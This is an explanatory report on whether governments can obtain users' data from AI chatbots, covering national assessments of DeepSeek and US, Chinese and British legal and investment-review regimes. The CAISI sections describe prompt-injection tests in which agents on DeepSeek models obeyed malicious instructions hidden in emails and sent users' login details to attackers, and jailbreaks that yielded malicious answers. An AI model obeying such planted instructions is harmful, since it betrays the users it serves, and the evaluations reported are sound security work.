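The question hardly arises for DeepSeek, because the company, its engineers and its servers are in China. It matters much more for a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, or for Chinese citizens who work at American companies, whom the Pentagon mentioned in its dispute with Anthropic.

Chinese leaders have repeatedly denied that they use companies in this way. Premier Li Keqiang said in 2019 that China did not and would not ask its companies to spy on other countries. In February 2025, after several governments had restricted DeepSeek, the Foreign Ministry said that Beijing had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, and never would. The ministry's denial covers only illegal collection and storage. An order under the Data Security Law for conversations already on a server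 in Hangzhou would be legal in China, so officials could issue one without contradicting it.

### American powers to compel data

The US government can also order companies to hand over data in secret. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid warrant must produce the data it controls even if that data is stored abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, in the form Congress passed in 2024, went further by letting the government direct communications providers to turn over the messages of foreigners outside the United States. A secret court approved the general rules each year but not each target. The 2024 version also widened the definition of a provider, which makes it harder for a chatbot company to argue that it isn't one.

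This reasoning looks much like the argument about China, and European judges have treated it that way. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the main agreement on sending personal data to the United States because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. The court did not require proof that the NSA had read a particular person's messages. A Brazilian ministry choosing between ChatGPT and DeepSeek would likewise find that a foreign government could obtain its conversations through either company.

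The United States and China differ in who can stop an intelligence order. Yahoo fought a demand made under a predecessor of Section 702 while the US government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. It lost in 2008 before a secret appeals court, and the public did not learn that Yahoo was the company until 2013. The process was not very open, but Yahoo got a hearing before judges who could have ruled for it, the court published a redacted opinion within months, and American companies now publish rough counts of the orders they receive. China has no comparable public record of a company contesting an intelligence order in court.

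### South Korea's spy agency and its privacy regulator

Two South Korean bodies examined DeepSeek within a few months of each other, with different powers and results.

The National Intelligence Service (NIS) reported first, on 9 February 2025, after what Asia Business Daily called a "technical verification". According to Ynet News' *South Korea spy agency says DeepSeek 'excessively' collects personal data*, the NIS said DeepSeek's app had a function that recorded keyboard input patterns, which can identify a person by how they type, and that the app communicated with servers of Chinese companies, including volceapplog.com. The agency added that DeepSeek used everything users typed for training, gave advertisers unlimited access to user data and kept the data in China, where the government could obtain it on request. The NIS had already told South Korean government bodies to take precautions.

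The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the privacy regulator, announced its findings on 24 April. The regulator could question DeepSeek, which supplied documents on its overseas transfers. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that between 15 January and 15 February DeepSeek sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking or telling the users. One of the Chinese companies was Volcano, a cloud provider affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It received the text of users' prompts and details of their devices and networks.

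The commission's estimate that this affected 1.5 million users may be much too high. DeepSeek had about 50,000 users a day in South Korea and had operated there for about a month. Since 50,000 multiplied by 30 days is exactly 1.5 million, the commission may have counted the same people again for each day they used the service.

DeepSeek told the commission that Volcano was a separate legal entity from ByteDance, and that it used Volcano's services to improve security and the user experience. The commission replied that neither purpose required sending Volcano whole prompts, and DeepSeek stopped doing so on 10 April. On 17 March, it had introduced a way for users to keep their prompts out of training.

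The regulator's findings support the part of the spy agency's statement that is easiest to check, because volceapplog.com is a Volcano address. The keystroke claim has weaker support. DeepSeek said it had never collected typing patterns in any country and had put the clause in its privacy policy prematurely, while still designing the service, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The company then deleted the clause. A privacy policy states what a company reserves the right to do, and its software may do more or less than that. A published recording of the app's decrypted traffic could have settled the matter, but the NIS's public statement did not include one.

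Nam Seok, who led the commission's investigation, said that ChatGPT and other services also send data abroad. He faulted DeepSeek for neither informing users nor obtaining their permission.

The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano, establish a legal basis for overseas transfers and publish its privacy policy in Korean. The recommendations were not binding, but would count as a formal correction order if DeepSeek accepted them within ten days. The company accepted them in part, revised its policy and resumed downloads on 28 April, as Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025) lists the case as concluded in November 2025.

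Italy's privacy regulator had a much less cooperative exchange with DeepSeek, which replied to its questions by asserting that EU data protection law did not apply to the company. The regulator banned DeepSeek from processing Italians' data the next day, 30 January 2025, and the ban was still in force a year later. Christakis and Raj suspect that some European regulators also misapplied the rules on international transfers, which cover organisations that send data they hold to recipients outside Europe. DeepSeek runs its app from Hangzhou and collects data directly from users in Italy, so its duties to keep the data secure and explain its use may be a better legal basis for a complaint.

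### Taiwan's test of five apps

Taipei Times (2025) reports that Taiwan's National Security Bureau, with two police and investigation agencies, tested five Chinese AI apps against 15 indicators from the digital ministry's security standard for mobile apps. The indicators covered personal data collection, excessive permissions, data sharing, system information and biometric data.

| App | Developer | Violations out of 15 |
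|---|---|---|
| Tongyi | Alibaba | 11 |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 10 |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 10 |
| Yiyan | Baidu | 9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 8 |

Common problems included requesting the user's location, collecting screenshots and requiring users to accept privacy terms. Many ordinary apps also ask for location data. The bureau's reported results do not include scores for ChatGPT, Gemini or a popular Taiwanese app, so readers cannot tell whether eight violations is unusual.

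DeepSeek did best on this test, yet it was the only one of the five that Taiwan had already barred from government devices. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs imposed that restriction in February 2025, nine months before the bureau published its results, explaining that DeepSeek, as a Chinese product, raised concerns about data crossing the border. Three days after the results appeared, a deputy minister said that government agencies could not use any Chinese-developed AI application, according to a second Taipei Times (2025) report. Taiwan's policy thus depended more on who controlled the app than on how it scored.

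The bureau also tested what the apps wrote. Some answers called Taiwan a province of China, and the models avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The bureau concluded from this that the Chinese government censors and controls the models' data systems. The answers are good evidence of censorship, which Chinese regulations on chatbots openly require, and they show that the companies obey the state on content. But a company can filter its chatbot's answers without giving anyone its customers' conversations, so the test only indirectly supports the claim about data.

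### The Czech warning

NÚKIB, the Czech cybersecurity agency, published the most detailed reasoning of any of these bodies. Its eight-page *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (9 July 2025) combines legal, political and software analysis. The agency also used classified information from Czech and foreign partners.

NÚKIB's legal section cites several laws beyond the usual ones. Under rules from 2021, for example, technology makers must report security flaws to a Chinese ministry within two days of finding them, and that ministry passes the reports to the Ministry of State Security. Chinese intelligence could therefore learn of a flaw in DeepSeek's app before users did. The section quotes Article 7 of the intelligence law but omits Article 14, which gives intelligence agencies the power to ask for help.

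The evidence of ties between DeepSeek and the Chinese government varies in strength. NÚKIB mentions that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a symposium hosted by China's premier, that the company has offices in a state-backed technology corridor, and that one of Liang's professors holds patents on vehicles for battlefield use. Much the same would be true of many successful Chinese technology founders. The agency's point about China's past conduct is stronger. A group linked to China's Ministry of State Security attacked an unclassified network at the Czech Foreign Ministry from 2022, which shows that Chinese intelligence wants Czech government information and will break the law to get it.

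NÚKIB judged that the mobile app "almost certainly" collects everything users enter, and said that Chinese authorities could access the servers where the company stores it. It confirmed the data sharing with ByteDance through its own analysis. Citing other sources, it also reported that data went to servers of Huawei and China Mobile. A partner agency said that the app sent data to a server in Russia managed by a company in the Alibaba group.

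On iPhones, the app turned off a protection that normally stops software from sending unencrypted data. It also used an outdated encryption method, 3DES, with the keys written into the app, so anyone who took the app apart could find them. The Android version did not properly check that it was connected to the genuine server, so a thief on the same café Wi-Fi could steal a password.

These flaws suggest poor engineering more than Chinese espionage. The Chinese state would not need to break the app's encryption to read data on a server in China, so the flaws mostly help other attackers, including criminals and other countries' spies. The same is true of a DeepSeek database that researchers found open on the internet soon after R1's release. It held more than a million log entries, which included chat histories and secret keys.

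NÚKIB rated the threat "High", which means "likely to very likely" on its legal scale, but did not define the event it considered likely. Elsewhere it was more direct, saying it was "highly likely" that China would use the capabilities of DeepSeek's products for intelligence activities. It based this forecast on China's laws, past operations and influence over companies. Masaryk University's security team, CSIRT-MU, told users in its *Warning* (2025) that the warning was precautionary and did not concern a specific incident.

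The agency also said that ten countries and territories had already acted against DeepSeek, and took their variety as a sign that they had assessed the risk objectively. The number is weaker evidence than it looks, because Italy had acted on privacy grounds and governments read each other's warnings. Taiwan's bureau, for example, later cited other countries' restrictions in its own announcement.

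The warning was not a ban, but it required operators of critical Czech systems to rate the threat as "High" in their risk assessments. The government then prohibited DeepSeek's products throughout the state administration, according to KSAT's *The Czech Republic bans DeepSeek in state administration over cybersecurity concerns* (2025).

### The American committee and the American laboratory

In its April 2025 investigation, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party said that DeepSeek "funnels" Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company. Radio Free Asia identified that company as China Mobile.

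In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that Feroot Security, a Canadian firm, had found code on DeepSeek's login page capable of sending data to China Mobile. Neither Feroot nor the outside experts who checked its work saw the page send data there when they logged in from North America, but they could not rule out that it did so for other users.

The committee also said that DeepSeek altered or suppressed up to 85% of its responses to suit the Communist Party. That figure only makes sense for answers to politically sensitive questions, since everyday requests, such as for a recipe, give DeepSeek no reason to censor its answers. The committee had no power to order DeepSeek to do anything, so it recommended tighter export controls and better preparation for surprises in AI.

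The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing centre, tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST summarised the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025. In one simulation, the models worked as agents handling a user's email and files, in which attackers had hidden malicious instructions. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, followed these instructions about 12 times as often, on average, as agents built on leading American models. Some sent the user's login details to the attacker. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

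DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. For V3.1, the rate was 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. These rates are compatible with the committee's 85% because CAISI counted misleading official claims, while the committee also counted answers that DeepSeek cut short or withheld.

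The centre's summary came with a quotation from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates". The test results are nonetheless more useful than a general warning, because other researchers can download the same models and repeat many of the tests. But the results cover only how the models behave and do not show where DeepSeek's app sends users' data.

### Location, legal reach and actual access

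News reports often conflate three different findings: that data goes to servers in China, that the Chinese state could demand it, and that the state has obtained it. Radio Free Asia's account of the House investigation says DeepSeek channels Americans' information "directly to the CCP", while the committee's own summary says the information goes to China through infrastructure linked to a Chinese company.

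| Body | Data goes to China | The state could demand it | The state has obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's NIS | Yes, from technical checks | Yes, from Chinese law | No instance reported |
| South Korea's PIPC | Yes, from company documents | Not part of its reported findings | No instance reported |
| Taiwan's security bureau | Yes | Yes, from Chinese law | No instance reported |
| NÚKIB | Yes, from its own and partners' analysis | Yes, from several laws | Forecast of intelligence use, no instance published |
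| House committee | Yes | Implied by its account of party control | No instance in its summary |
| CAISI | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The first finding is very secure because DeepSeek's own policy matches it. The second is well supported under any of the lawyers' readings of Article 7. For the third, the closest thing to a public claim came from an unnamed senior State Department official, who told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was sharing user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. The official may have had good intelligence but gave no evidence that outsiders could check.

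More inspections of the app are unlikely to settle the third question. An analyst with a test phone can trace a prompt to a server in China, but can't see whether a state security officer then copies it from the server. Evidence of that would have to come from a leaked document, an employee, an intercepted message or the company's internal logs. For example, ByteDance admitted in December 2022 that an internal investigation had found its staff looking up American journalists' TikTok data to trace leaks. Those staff were working for the company rather than the state.

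A government does not need proof of the third finding to bar its own officials from using the app, because they can easily switch to another chatbot and a ministry cannot retrieve its prompts once someone has copied them. The same evidence would be far too weak to justify accusing DeepSeek's engineers of spying.

### What running the weights locally changes

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download them and run the models without its app. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that organisations can do this while keeping control of their own data. If a hospital in Brno ran R1 on its own machines with no outside connection, its doctors' questions would stay in the hospital, and DeepSeek would have none to hand over if ordered to.

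NÚKIB accepted this reasoning. Its warning exempts DeepSeek's open models when an organisation runs them locally and they cannot communicate with the company's servers. The agency limited the exemption to models whose entire source code is public and open to analysis, but this condition overstates how much anyone can inspect. R1's weights are hundreds of billions of numbers, which no analyst can read as a programmer reads code, and DeepSeek has not released the full training data. Because inspection is so limited, the hospital's protection comes from the missing network connection.

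Many organisations cannot afford the hardware for the largest models and rent it from a cloud provider instead. Microsoft, for example, began offering R1 on its own cloud in January 2025. The prompts then go to Microsoft, so the concern about legally compelled disclosure applies to the United States instead of China. DeepSeek's own programming interface, however, lets other companies build its models into their products. NÚKIB warned that this interface sends data to China and that people using such products may not know DeepSeek is involved.

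Any political slant or weak resistance to hijacking is in the model's weights, so running the model locally does not remove it. If a locally run agent has internet access and follows instructions hidden in an email, it can still send a password to whoever wrote them.

### Assessments of newer Chinese services

American evaluators continued testing Chinese models in 2026 and found that some of the weaknesses in DeepSeek's models were not common to all of them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against the Beijing company's model. When an automated system designed attacks specifically for GLM-5.2, the model resisted for less time than closed American models but longer than the other open-weight models tested. CAISI also found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese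 but fairly open in English.

For data protection, the setup of the GLM-5.2 tests matters as much as the scores. The evaluators downloaded the weights of Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models and ran them on servers they controlled instead of using either company's online service. They cautioned that results on those services might differ, particularly for security. According to CAISI, they ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in the same way on rented cloud processors. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking ability. None of these tests could reveal what Z.ai or Moonshot AI records about its customers, how long it keeps the records or which other companies receive them.

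In September 2025, NÚKIB moved from addressing individual apps to issuing a broader warning. It warned against sending system and user data to mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, or to organisations based there, and against letting anyone there administer equipment remotely (NÚKIB, 2025). This warning applies to a new chatbot from the day it launches, before anyone has inspected it. The United States similarly restricts transfers of large sets of personal data to recipients linked to China, whatever the product.

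## Reviews of investors, owners and access to bulk data

An American AI company can keep all its records in the United States and still give a foreign government a way to reach them, for example by selling shares to a foreign investor or hiring engineers who live abroad. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments, the Justice Department regulates access to large sets of personal data, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) examines the foreign ties of companies that want classified contracts. Officials can use all three procedures before anyone has stolen anything, because they assess what an owner or employee could do. This takes far less evidence than a criminal case.

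### How CFIUS analyses a deal

CFIUS can review any transaction that could give a foreign person control of an American business. Since February 2020 it has also been able to review some smaller stakes in companies that hold sensitive personal data, make critical technologies or run critical infrastructure. Once the parties file a formal notice, the committee has 45 days to review the deal and can take another 45 to investigate it.

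Under 31 CFR 800.102 (reprinted by CustomsMobile), CFIUS must carry out a "risk-based analysis" before it suspends a deal, attaches a condition to it or refers it to the president. The analysis must include credible evidence of the risk. It considers whether the foreign buyer poses a threat, whether the American business is vulnerable, and what the consequences could be. The Director of National Intelligence contributes a classified assessment of the threat.

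The president can block a deal on credible evidence that the buyer "might take action" that threatens national security, and Directive 203 does not assign a probability to the word "might". Courts cannot review the president's decision itself, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that Ralls, a Chinese-owned wind-farm company, had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond.

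CFIUS must also find that other laws do not adequately protect national security, according to its account of the framework.

CFIUS staff published a matrix that sorts the risks into eight categories. An AI company could fall under personal data security because of its customer logs, technology transfer because of its weights and methods, and product integrity if the armed forces use its model. In the personal data category, the threat is a buyer that has shown the intent and capability either to exploit the data or to take actions that could give someone access to it. The second part of that definition could cover a buyer that has no interest in spying but lets its engineers in a rival state handle the records.

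### Which personal data counts

CFIUS defines sensitive personal data in another regulation, 31 CFR 800.241, which CustomsMobile also reprints. The data must identify people and belong to one of ten categories, which include health, location, fingerprint or face templates, security-clearance records and financial details that could reveal hardship. The business must also meet at least one of these conditions:

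- It tailors its products to a military, intelligence or homeland security agency, or to that agency's staff or contractors.
- It has held such data on more than one million people at some point in the past 12 months.
- It has a demonstrated aim of holding data on that many people, and the data is an integral part of its main product.

Identifiable genetic test results count however few people they cover.

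The examples in the regulation show that the threshold of one million people is easier to reach than it sounds. A company with financial data on 400,000 people and health data on another 700,000 meets it, because the categories are added together. So does a company that usually holds 900,000 health records but briefly held 1,100,000. A mapping start-up with far fewer users also meets the threshold because it told potential investors that it expected more than a million within two years. AI start-ups often make similar forecasts.

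The definition does not clearly cover a person's conversation with a chatbot. It covers private messages between users, but only if helping users communicate with each other is a primary purpose of the product. A chatbot conversation could still count as health data if the person described an illness. Model weights and unpublished research are not personal data, although they may count as critical technology if export controls apply to them.

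The million-person threshold matters only for investments that don't give the investor control, and control depends more on rights than on percentages. In one of the regulation's examples, a foreign fund with 7% of a company's voting shares controls it because the fund can also terminate the company's significant contracts. In another, an investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not have control. If the second company held enough sensitive data, CFIUS could still review the investment because of the board seat.

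### Remedies and the sale of Grindr

CFIUS can clear a deal, negotiate or impose conditions, or recommend that the president block it. A matrix from its staff lists sample conditions, including separate storage for protected data, limits on who can open it, periodic reviews of source code, and outside auditors. The committee must be able to verify that the company is complying. In 2024 it disclosed that it had fined T-Mobile $60 million for failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly, as the company's agreement required. A Treasury rule issued that November, discussed in Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*, raised the maximum fine for many violations from $250,000 to at least $5 million.

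Sometimes the committee decides that no conditions would be enough and the owner must sell. The best-known case involving data is Grindr, a dating app for gay, bisexual, transgender and queer people. Kunlun, a Beijing games company, bought a majority stake in 2016 for $93 million and the rest in 2018, without asking CFIUS to clear the purchase. According to HeraldLIVE's *US puts pressure on Grindr’s Chinese owner to swipe left* (2019), Grindr held its users' locations, their messages and, in some cases, their HIV status. It had about 27 million users.

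In 2019 CFIUS told Kunlun that its ownership of Grindr was a national-security risk. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb pointed out in *CFIUS Forces Kunlun to Unwind 2016 Acquisition of Grindr* (2019) that the committee can undo a completed deal that it never cleared. Fortune (2019) reported that Kunlun agreed to sell the app by June 2020 or hand it to a trustee, and in the meantime not to look at members' information or send it to China.

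The committee never published its reasoning. Outsiders have inferred that it was concerned because a spy could use the messages to blackmail a soldier or official, and the Chinese state had power over the owner. Reuters reported in May 2019 that, according to eight former employees, Kunlun had given engineers in Beijing access to Grindr's database in early 2018. Reuters found no evidence that anyone had misused the data. As with DeepSeek, the public evidence shows that people in China could read the data, but not that the Chinese state did.

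Kunlun sold Grindr to San Vicente Acquisition for $620 million in 2020, with approval from CFIUS. Reuters then found that the buyers had financial and personal links to Kunlun, according to the South China Morning Post. CFIUS may have known about the links and judged them harmless, but outsiders cannot tell because of its confidentiality rules.

In April 2019, the same year as the Grindr case, CNBC reported that CFIUS was also forcing iCarbonX, a Chinese firm, to give up its majority stake in PatientsLikeMe, an online network for people with illnesses. PatientsLikeMe had about 700,000 members, fewer than the million-person threshold, but the threshold would not have mattered because a majority stake gives control.

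### The Justice Department's data rule

CFIUS could do nothing about an American company that simply sold its customers' records to a buyer in Beijing. The Justice Department's Data Security Program, 28 CFR Part 202, has covered such sales since April 2025. In *Data Security*, the department calls its rules "effectively export controls" on data.

The rule names six countries of concern: China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It restricts dealings with their governments and with "covered persons". A foreign organisation is a covered person if it is headquartered or incorporated in one of the six countries, or if those governments or other covered persons own at least half of it. Foreign individuals are covered if they live mainly in one of the countries, or work for its government or for a covered organisation. The attorney general can also designate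 anyone, anywhere, who is likely to act for a country of concern.

Citizenship alone does not make someone a covered person. DOJ's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* gives the example of Chinese and Russian citizens in the United States, who count as "U.S. persons" unless the attorney general has designated them individually. A Russian citizen living in Germany is not covered either, unless they work for the Russian government or a covered organisation.

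The rule applies once a dataset passes a threshold for its type, counted over the previous 12 months:

| Type of data | More than | How an AI company might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people | Training data for a drug-discovery model |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people | Tumour samples for a cancer model |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people | Voice prints that identify callers |
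| Precise location | 1,000 devices | Logs from a driving assistant |
| Health | 10,000 people | Questions to a symptom chatbot |
| Finance | 10,000 people | Card histories for a fraud detector |
| Linked personal identifiers | 100,000 people | Names tied to device or passport numbers |

If a dataset mixes types, the lowest threshold among them applies. Data about certain government sites, or data that a seller markets as belonging to government staff, has no minimum. Anonymised and encrypted records also count under this rule, whereas CFIUS generally ignores anonymised data that nobody in the deal can trace back to a person.

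American companies are banned outright from selling or licensing bulk personal data to covered persons, or giving them access to bulk genomes and similar biological data. The Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) gives an example involving AI, in which the American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on Americans' health records and licenses the chatbot to its parent. Even if the subsidiary never sends the records themselves, the licence counts as an illegal sale of the data if the subsidiary knows, or should know, that the chatbot can reproduce them when prompted.

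### Vendors, employees and investors under the rule

Other deals, called "restricted" transactions, are legal if the company takes precautions. They are agreements with vendors, employees or investors that would give a covered person access to bulk data. Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz (2026) explain in *Act before the notice arrives* that the company must follow CISA's security requirements, run a written compliance programme, pay for an independent audit every year and keep records for at least ten years. The security requirements include masking, encryption and access controls, which must prevent the covered person from reading data that identifies anyone.

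Vendors include cloud providers, software developers and independent contractors. If a labelling firm in Shenzhen tagged the medical scans of 20,000 Americans for a US laboratory, the contract would be restricted.

**Employees** include executives and board members as well as engineers. In one Federal Register example close to the work of an AI company, a US firm has collected face scans from public photos to train facial-recognition software. To run the database, it wants to hire a project manager who lives in a country of concern. The firm may hire that person only if it takes the required precautions.

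**Investors** are covered unless their stake is passive. A passive stake must be below 10%, carry no board seat or say in strategy, and take a form such as publicly traded shares or a limited partnership in a fund. For other stakes, a contract that forbids the investor to see the data is not enough to avoid the rule, because the Justice Department assumes that a shareholder with real influence over a company can get access to its data anyway.

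Some investments fall under both this rule and CFIUS. If CFIUS finds that the rule's precautions resolve the risk, it takes no action and the rule continues to apply. If it finds them inadequate, it can negotiate a stricter agreement, which replaces the rule for that investment if CFIUS explicitly says so.

### The rule in 2026

The rule changed little during its first year and a half. Its remaining audit and reporting duties took effect in October 2025. The government's online text, eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*, still listed the same definitions in July 2026, and Anderson and colleagues counted the same six countries in August.

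As of late 2025, the department had not published any enforcement actions under the rule (LexBlog, 2025). Anderson and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that "enforcement is active", but every case they named was a private lawsuit. A company that violates the rule can face a civil fine of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison.

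Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the rule, so they sue under a federal wiretapping law. That law usually allows a website to pass on a user's communications if one party has consented, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or other legal wrong. The plaintiffs argue that sending the data to companies linked to China was such a wrong because it broke the rule. In June 2026 a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss one of these suits, against the advertising company Index Exchange, but the ruling did not establish that any data reached a covered person. Plaintiffs have brought similar claims against Google.

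### FOCI reviews for classified work

DCSA's review starts when a company needs a facility clearance, the official permission to hold classified information. Under 32 CFR Part 117, a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it has used it, to affect the company's management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm work on a classified contract.

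The company discloses its foreign ties on Standard Form 328. The form's ten questions cover foreign holders of 5% or more of the company's voting shares, directors and executives who are not US citizens, and any foreign right to choose directors. They also cover contracts with foreign persons, foreign debts and foreign income. A company must report foreign income if it earns 5% or more of its revenue from a single foreign source, or 30% or more from foreign sources overall. AI companies with large overseas businesses could easily answer yes to several questions.

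A yes does not disqualify the company. DCSA considers, among other things, the foreign country's record of spying on the United States, whether a foreign government is among the owners, how sensitive the classified work is, and how well the company has followed security rules before. The remedy depends on how much power the foreign interest has:

| Foreign interest | Usual remedy | What changes |
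|---|---|---|
| Minority stake without a right to a board seat | Board resolution | The directors formally exclude the shareholder from classified information |
| Minority stake with a board seat but no effective control | Security control agreement | The shareholder keeps the seat, and an approved outside director helps oversee security |
| Effective ownership or control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a voice in the business, under closer supervision and sometimes with limits on the most secret work |
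| Effective ownership or control that needs stronger separation | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens run the company, and the owner keeps its profits and a say in a few major decisions |

Under the three kinds of agreement in the lower rows, a committee of cleared directors and managers monitors security, and the company follows written plans for matters such as visits and emails between it and the foreign owner. DCSA reviews compliance each year. The system relies heavily on honest disclosure because the agency is short of inspectors.

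These remedies protect classified information and the contracts that involve it. If an AI company puts its defence work in a separate cleared subsidiary, DCSA may have no say over who reads the parent's customer conversations.

### A worked example

Suppose a company in Boston is training a diagnostic model on the health records of 50,000 Americans. The records contain no genetic test results. The company sells to civilian hospitals, makes no export-controlled technology and does not expect to reach a million patients. It wants to hire an engineer who lives in Shenzhen and another who is a Chinese citizen living in San Jose, California. Both jobs would require access to the records. The company also wants to sell 8% of its voting shares, with one of seven board seats, to a Singapore fund in which investors from mainland China hold 40%.

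| | Data rule | CFIUS | FOCI, if the company seeks classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer in Shenzhen | Covered person; the company may hire the engineer only with the security measures, audits and records | No power over an ordinary hire | The company would probably have to disclose the contract and keep the engineer away from classified work |
| Chinese citizen in San Jose | US person; no restriction | No power over an ordinary hire | The form asks about non-citizens only if they are directors or executives |
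| Singapore fund | Not covered, since Chinese investors hold less than half of it | No review, since the fund lacks control and the company holds too few records | The company must disclose the 8% stake; the board seat points to a security control agreement |

Small changes in the facts would change these results. With 9,000 health records instead of 50,000, the company could give the Shenzhen engineer full access without breaking the data rule. If the records included the genomes of 101 people, the company could not give the engineer access to the genomes, even in encrypted form. If Chinese investors raised their share of the fund from 40% to 50%, the fund would become a covered person, and its board seat would make the investment restricted. If the fund could veto the dismissal of senior executives, it would probably control the company, and CFIUS could then review the deal despite the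 small number of records.

The company holds health data on 50,000 people, which is above the Justice Department's threshold of 10,000 but below the one million that CFIUS requires for a minority stake. The gap between the thresholds makes some sense, because the data rule covers only buyers, vendors, employees and investors with ties to six countries, while CFIUS can review investors from almost anywhere. But it also allows a minority investor from a friendly country to sit on the board of a fairly sensitive company without any federal review.

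The data rule treats the two engineers differently because of where they live. Police in Shenzhen can question the engineer who lives there at any time, and the employer in Boston might never hear of it. The engineer in San Jose could face pressure through relatives in China, but the rule leaves that risk to the employer and to separate rules on security clearances and deemed exports. If the San Jose engineer moved to Shenzhen and kept working remotely, the company would have to apply the precautions. A two-week family visit would not require them, because the test is where a person mainly lives.

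None of these results depends on either engineer's loyalty. The label "covered person" describes legal status and location, and a company that treated it as evidence of spying would misread the rule.

### Gulf investors in American AI companies

State-linked funds from the Persian Gulf have become some of the largest foreign investors in American AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic too.

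CFIUS has not published a decision on any of these stakes and may not have reviewed some of them. An investor in which a foreign government holds at least 49% must file when it acquires 25% or more of a company that holds sensitive data. A fund that buys 2% of a laboratory is far below the 25% threshold, although it may have to file under a separate rule for export-controlled technology. CFIUS can still open a review itself if the stake brings a board seat or access to unpublished technical information.

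The data rule does not cover Gulf investors as such, because no Gulf Arab state is among the six countries of concern.

In the public cases, American officials mostly worried about the investors' ties to China. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the US government had forced Prosperity7, a fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company, to sell its stake in Rain AI, a chip start-up that OpenAI's Sam Altman had backed. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company. Although this was an American investment abroad, American officials pressed G42 to cut its ties to Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, and the two companies signed an assurance agreement they had developed with both governments.

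In February 2025 the Trump administration adopted a similar bargain as general policy. It promised faster reviews for investors from allied and partner countries if they kept their distance from America's adversaries. In January 2026 MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, took 15% of the joint venture that now runs TikTok in the United States. The administration accepted the fund as part of the solution to Chinese access to Americans' data.

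Reviewers who ask only about China overlook what a Gulf government might want for itself. The Emirates have shown intent and capability in espionage. In 2021, three former American intelligence and military personnel admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that they had helped an Emirati company hack computers and phones around the world, including in the United States. This history belongs in the threat part of an assessment, though it is not evidence that MGX has sought anyone's training data. The public cannot tell how much weight CFIUS gives it.

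Investors can also gain influence without any formal rights. According to Wired, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in July 2025 that the prospect of further investment could give Gulf states some soft power over the company. A passive shareholder has no veto to disclose, but managers may still hesitate to refuse its requests if they hope it will join the next funding round.

### The British equivalent

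Britain's National Security and Investment Act has been in force since January 2022. Buyers must notify the government before they acquire more than 25% of a company in one of the listed sensitive sectors, which include AI. Officials can also call in other deals for review, generally for up to five years after completion. The Act has no threshold for personal data, and it applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones.

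British ministers consider how someone could use the target to harm national security, who the buyer is, and what the deal would let the buyer do. K2 Integrity, a consulting firm, equates these with CFIUS's threat, vulnerability and consequence. The match is loose because the British framework treats the amount of control as a separate factor and does not separate vulnerability from consequence.

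The Act also covers some deals in which nobody buys a company. In July 2022 the government used it to stop a Beijing firm from licensing vision-sensing technology from the University of Manchester. CFIUS usually has no power over a simple licence, although American export controls may apply.

### Influence without ownership

A company can come under foreign influence without selling any shares. A customer that provides a third of the company's revenue can ask for early access to a model, and a contractor may see more raw data than any board member. A foreign laboratory can also buy the data it needs. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) reports that American firms sell specialised training data to Chinese laboratories, which use it in their models, while Washington concentrates on chips.

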